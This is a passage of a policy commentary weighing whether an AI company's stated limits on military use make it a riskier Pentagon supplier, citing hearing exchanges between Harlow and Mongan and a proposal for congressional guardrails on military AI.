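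Harlow replied at the July hearing that AI differs from ordinary equipment. The army can take a rifle apart to check it, but nobody can inspect a large model that way, so the buyer has to trust the maker. Mongan answered that this is true of every leading developer. Harlow's argument justifies careful testing and a preference for suppliers the Pentagon trusts, but it does not explain why a supplier that states its limits is more dangerous than one that states none.

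The democratic objection is stronger when there are fewer suppliers. If one company made the only usable model, its terms would in effect become national policy that voters could not change. Eight companies are willing to serve the Pentagon, so Anthropic's refusal limits only what Anthropic sells. It also prevents very little, because the Pentagon can use other models for the same work.

Legislation could satisfy both sides. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, by Allison McManus, urges lawmakers to put limits on military AI into the defence bill. Limits written by Congress would come from people voters can remove, as Thayer wants, and would bind the Pentagon no matter which company it bought from.
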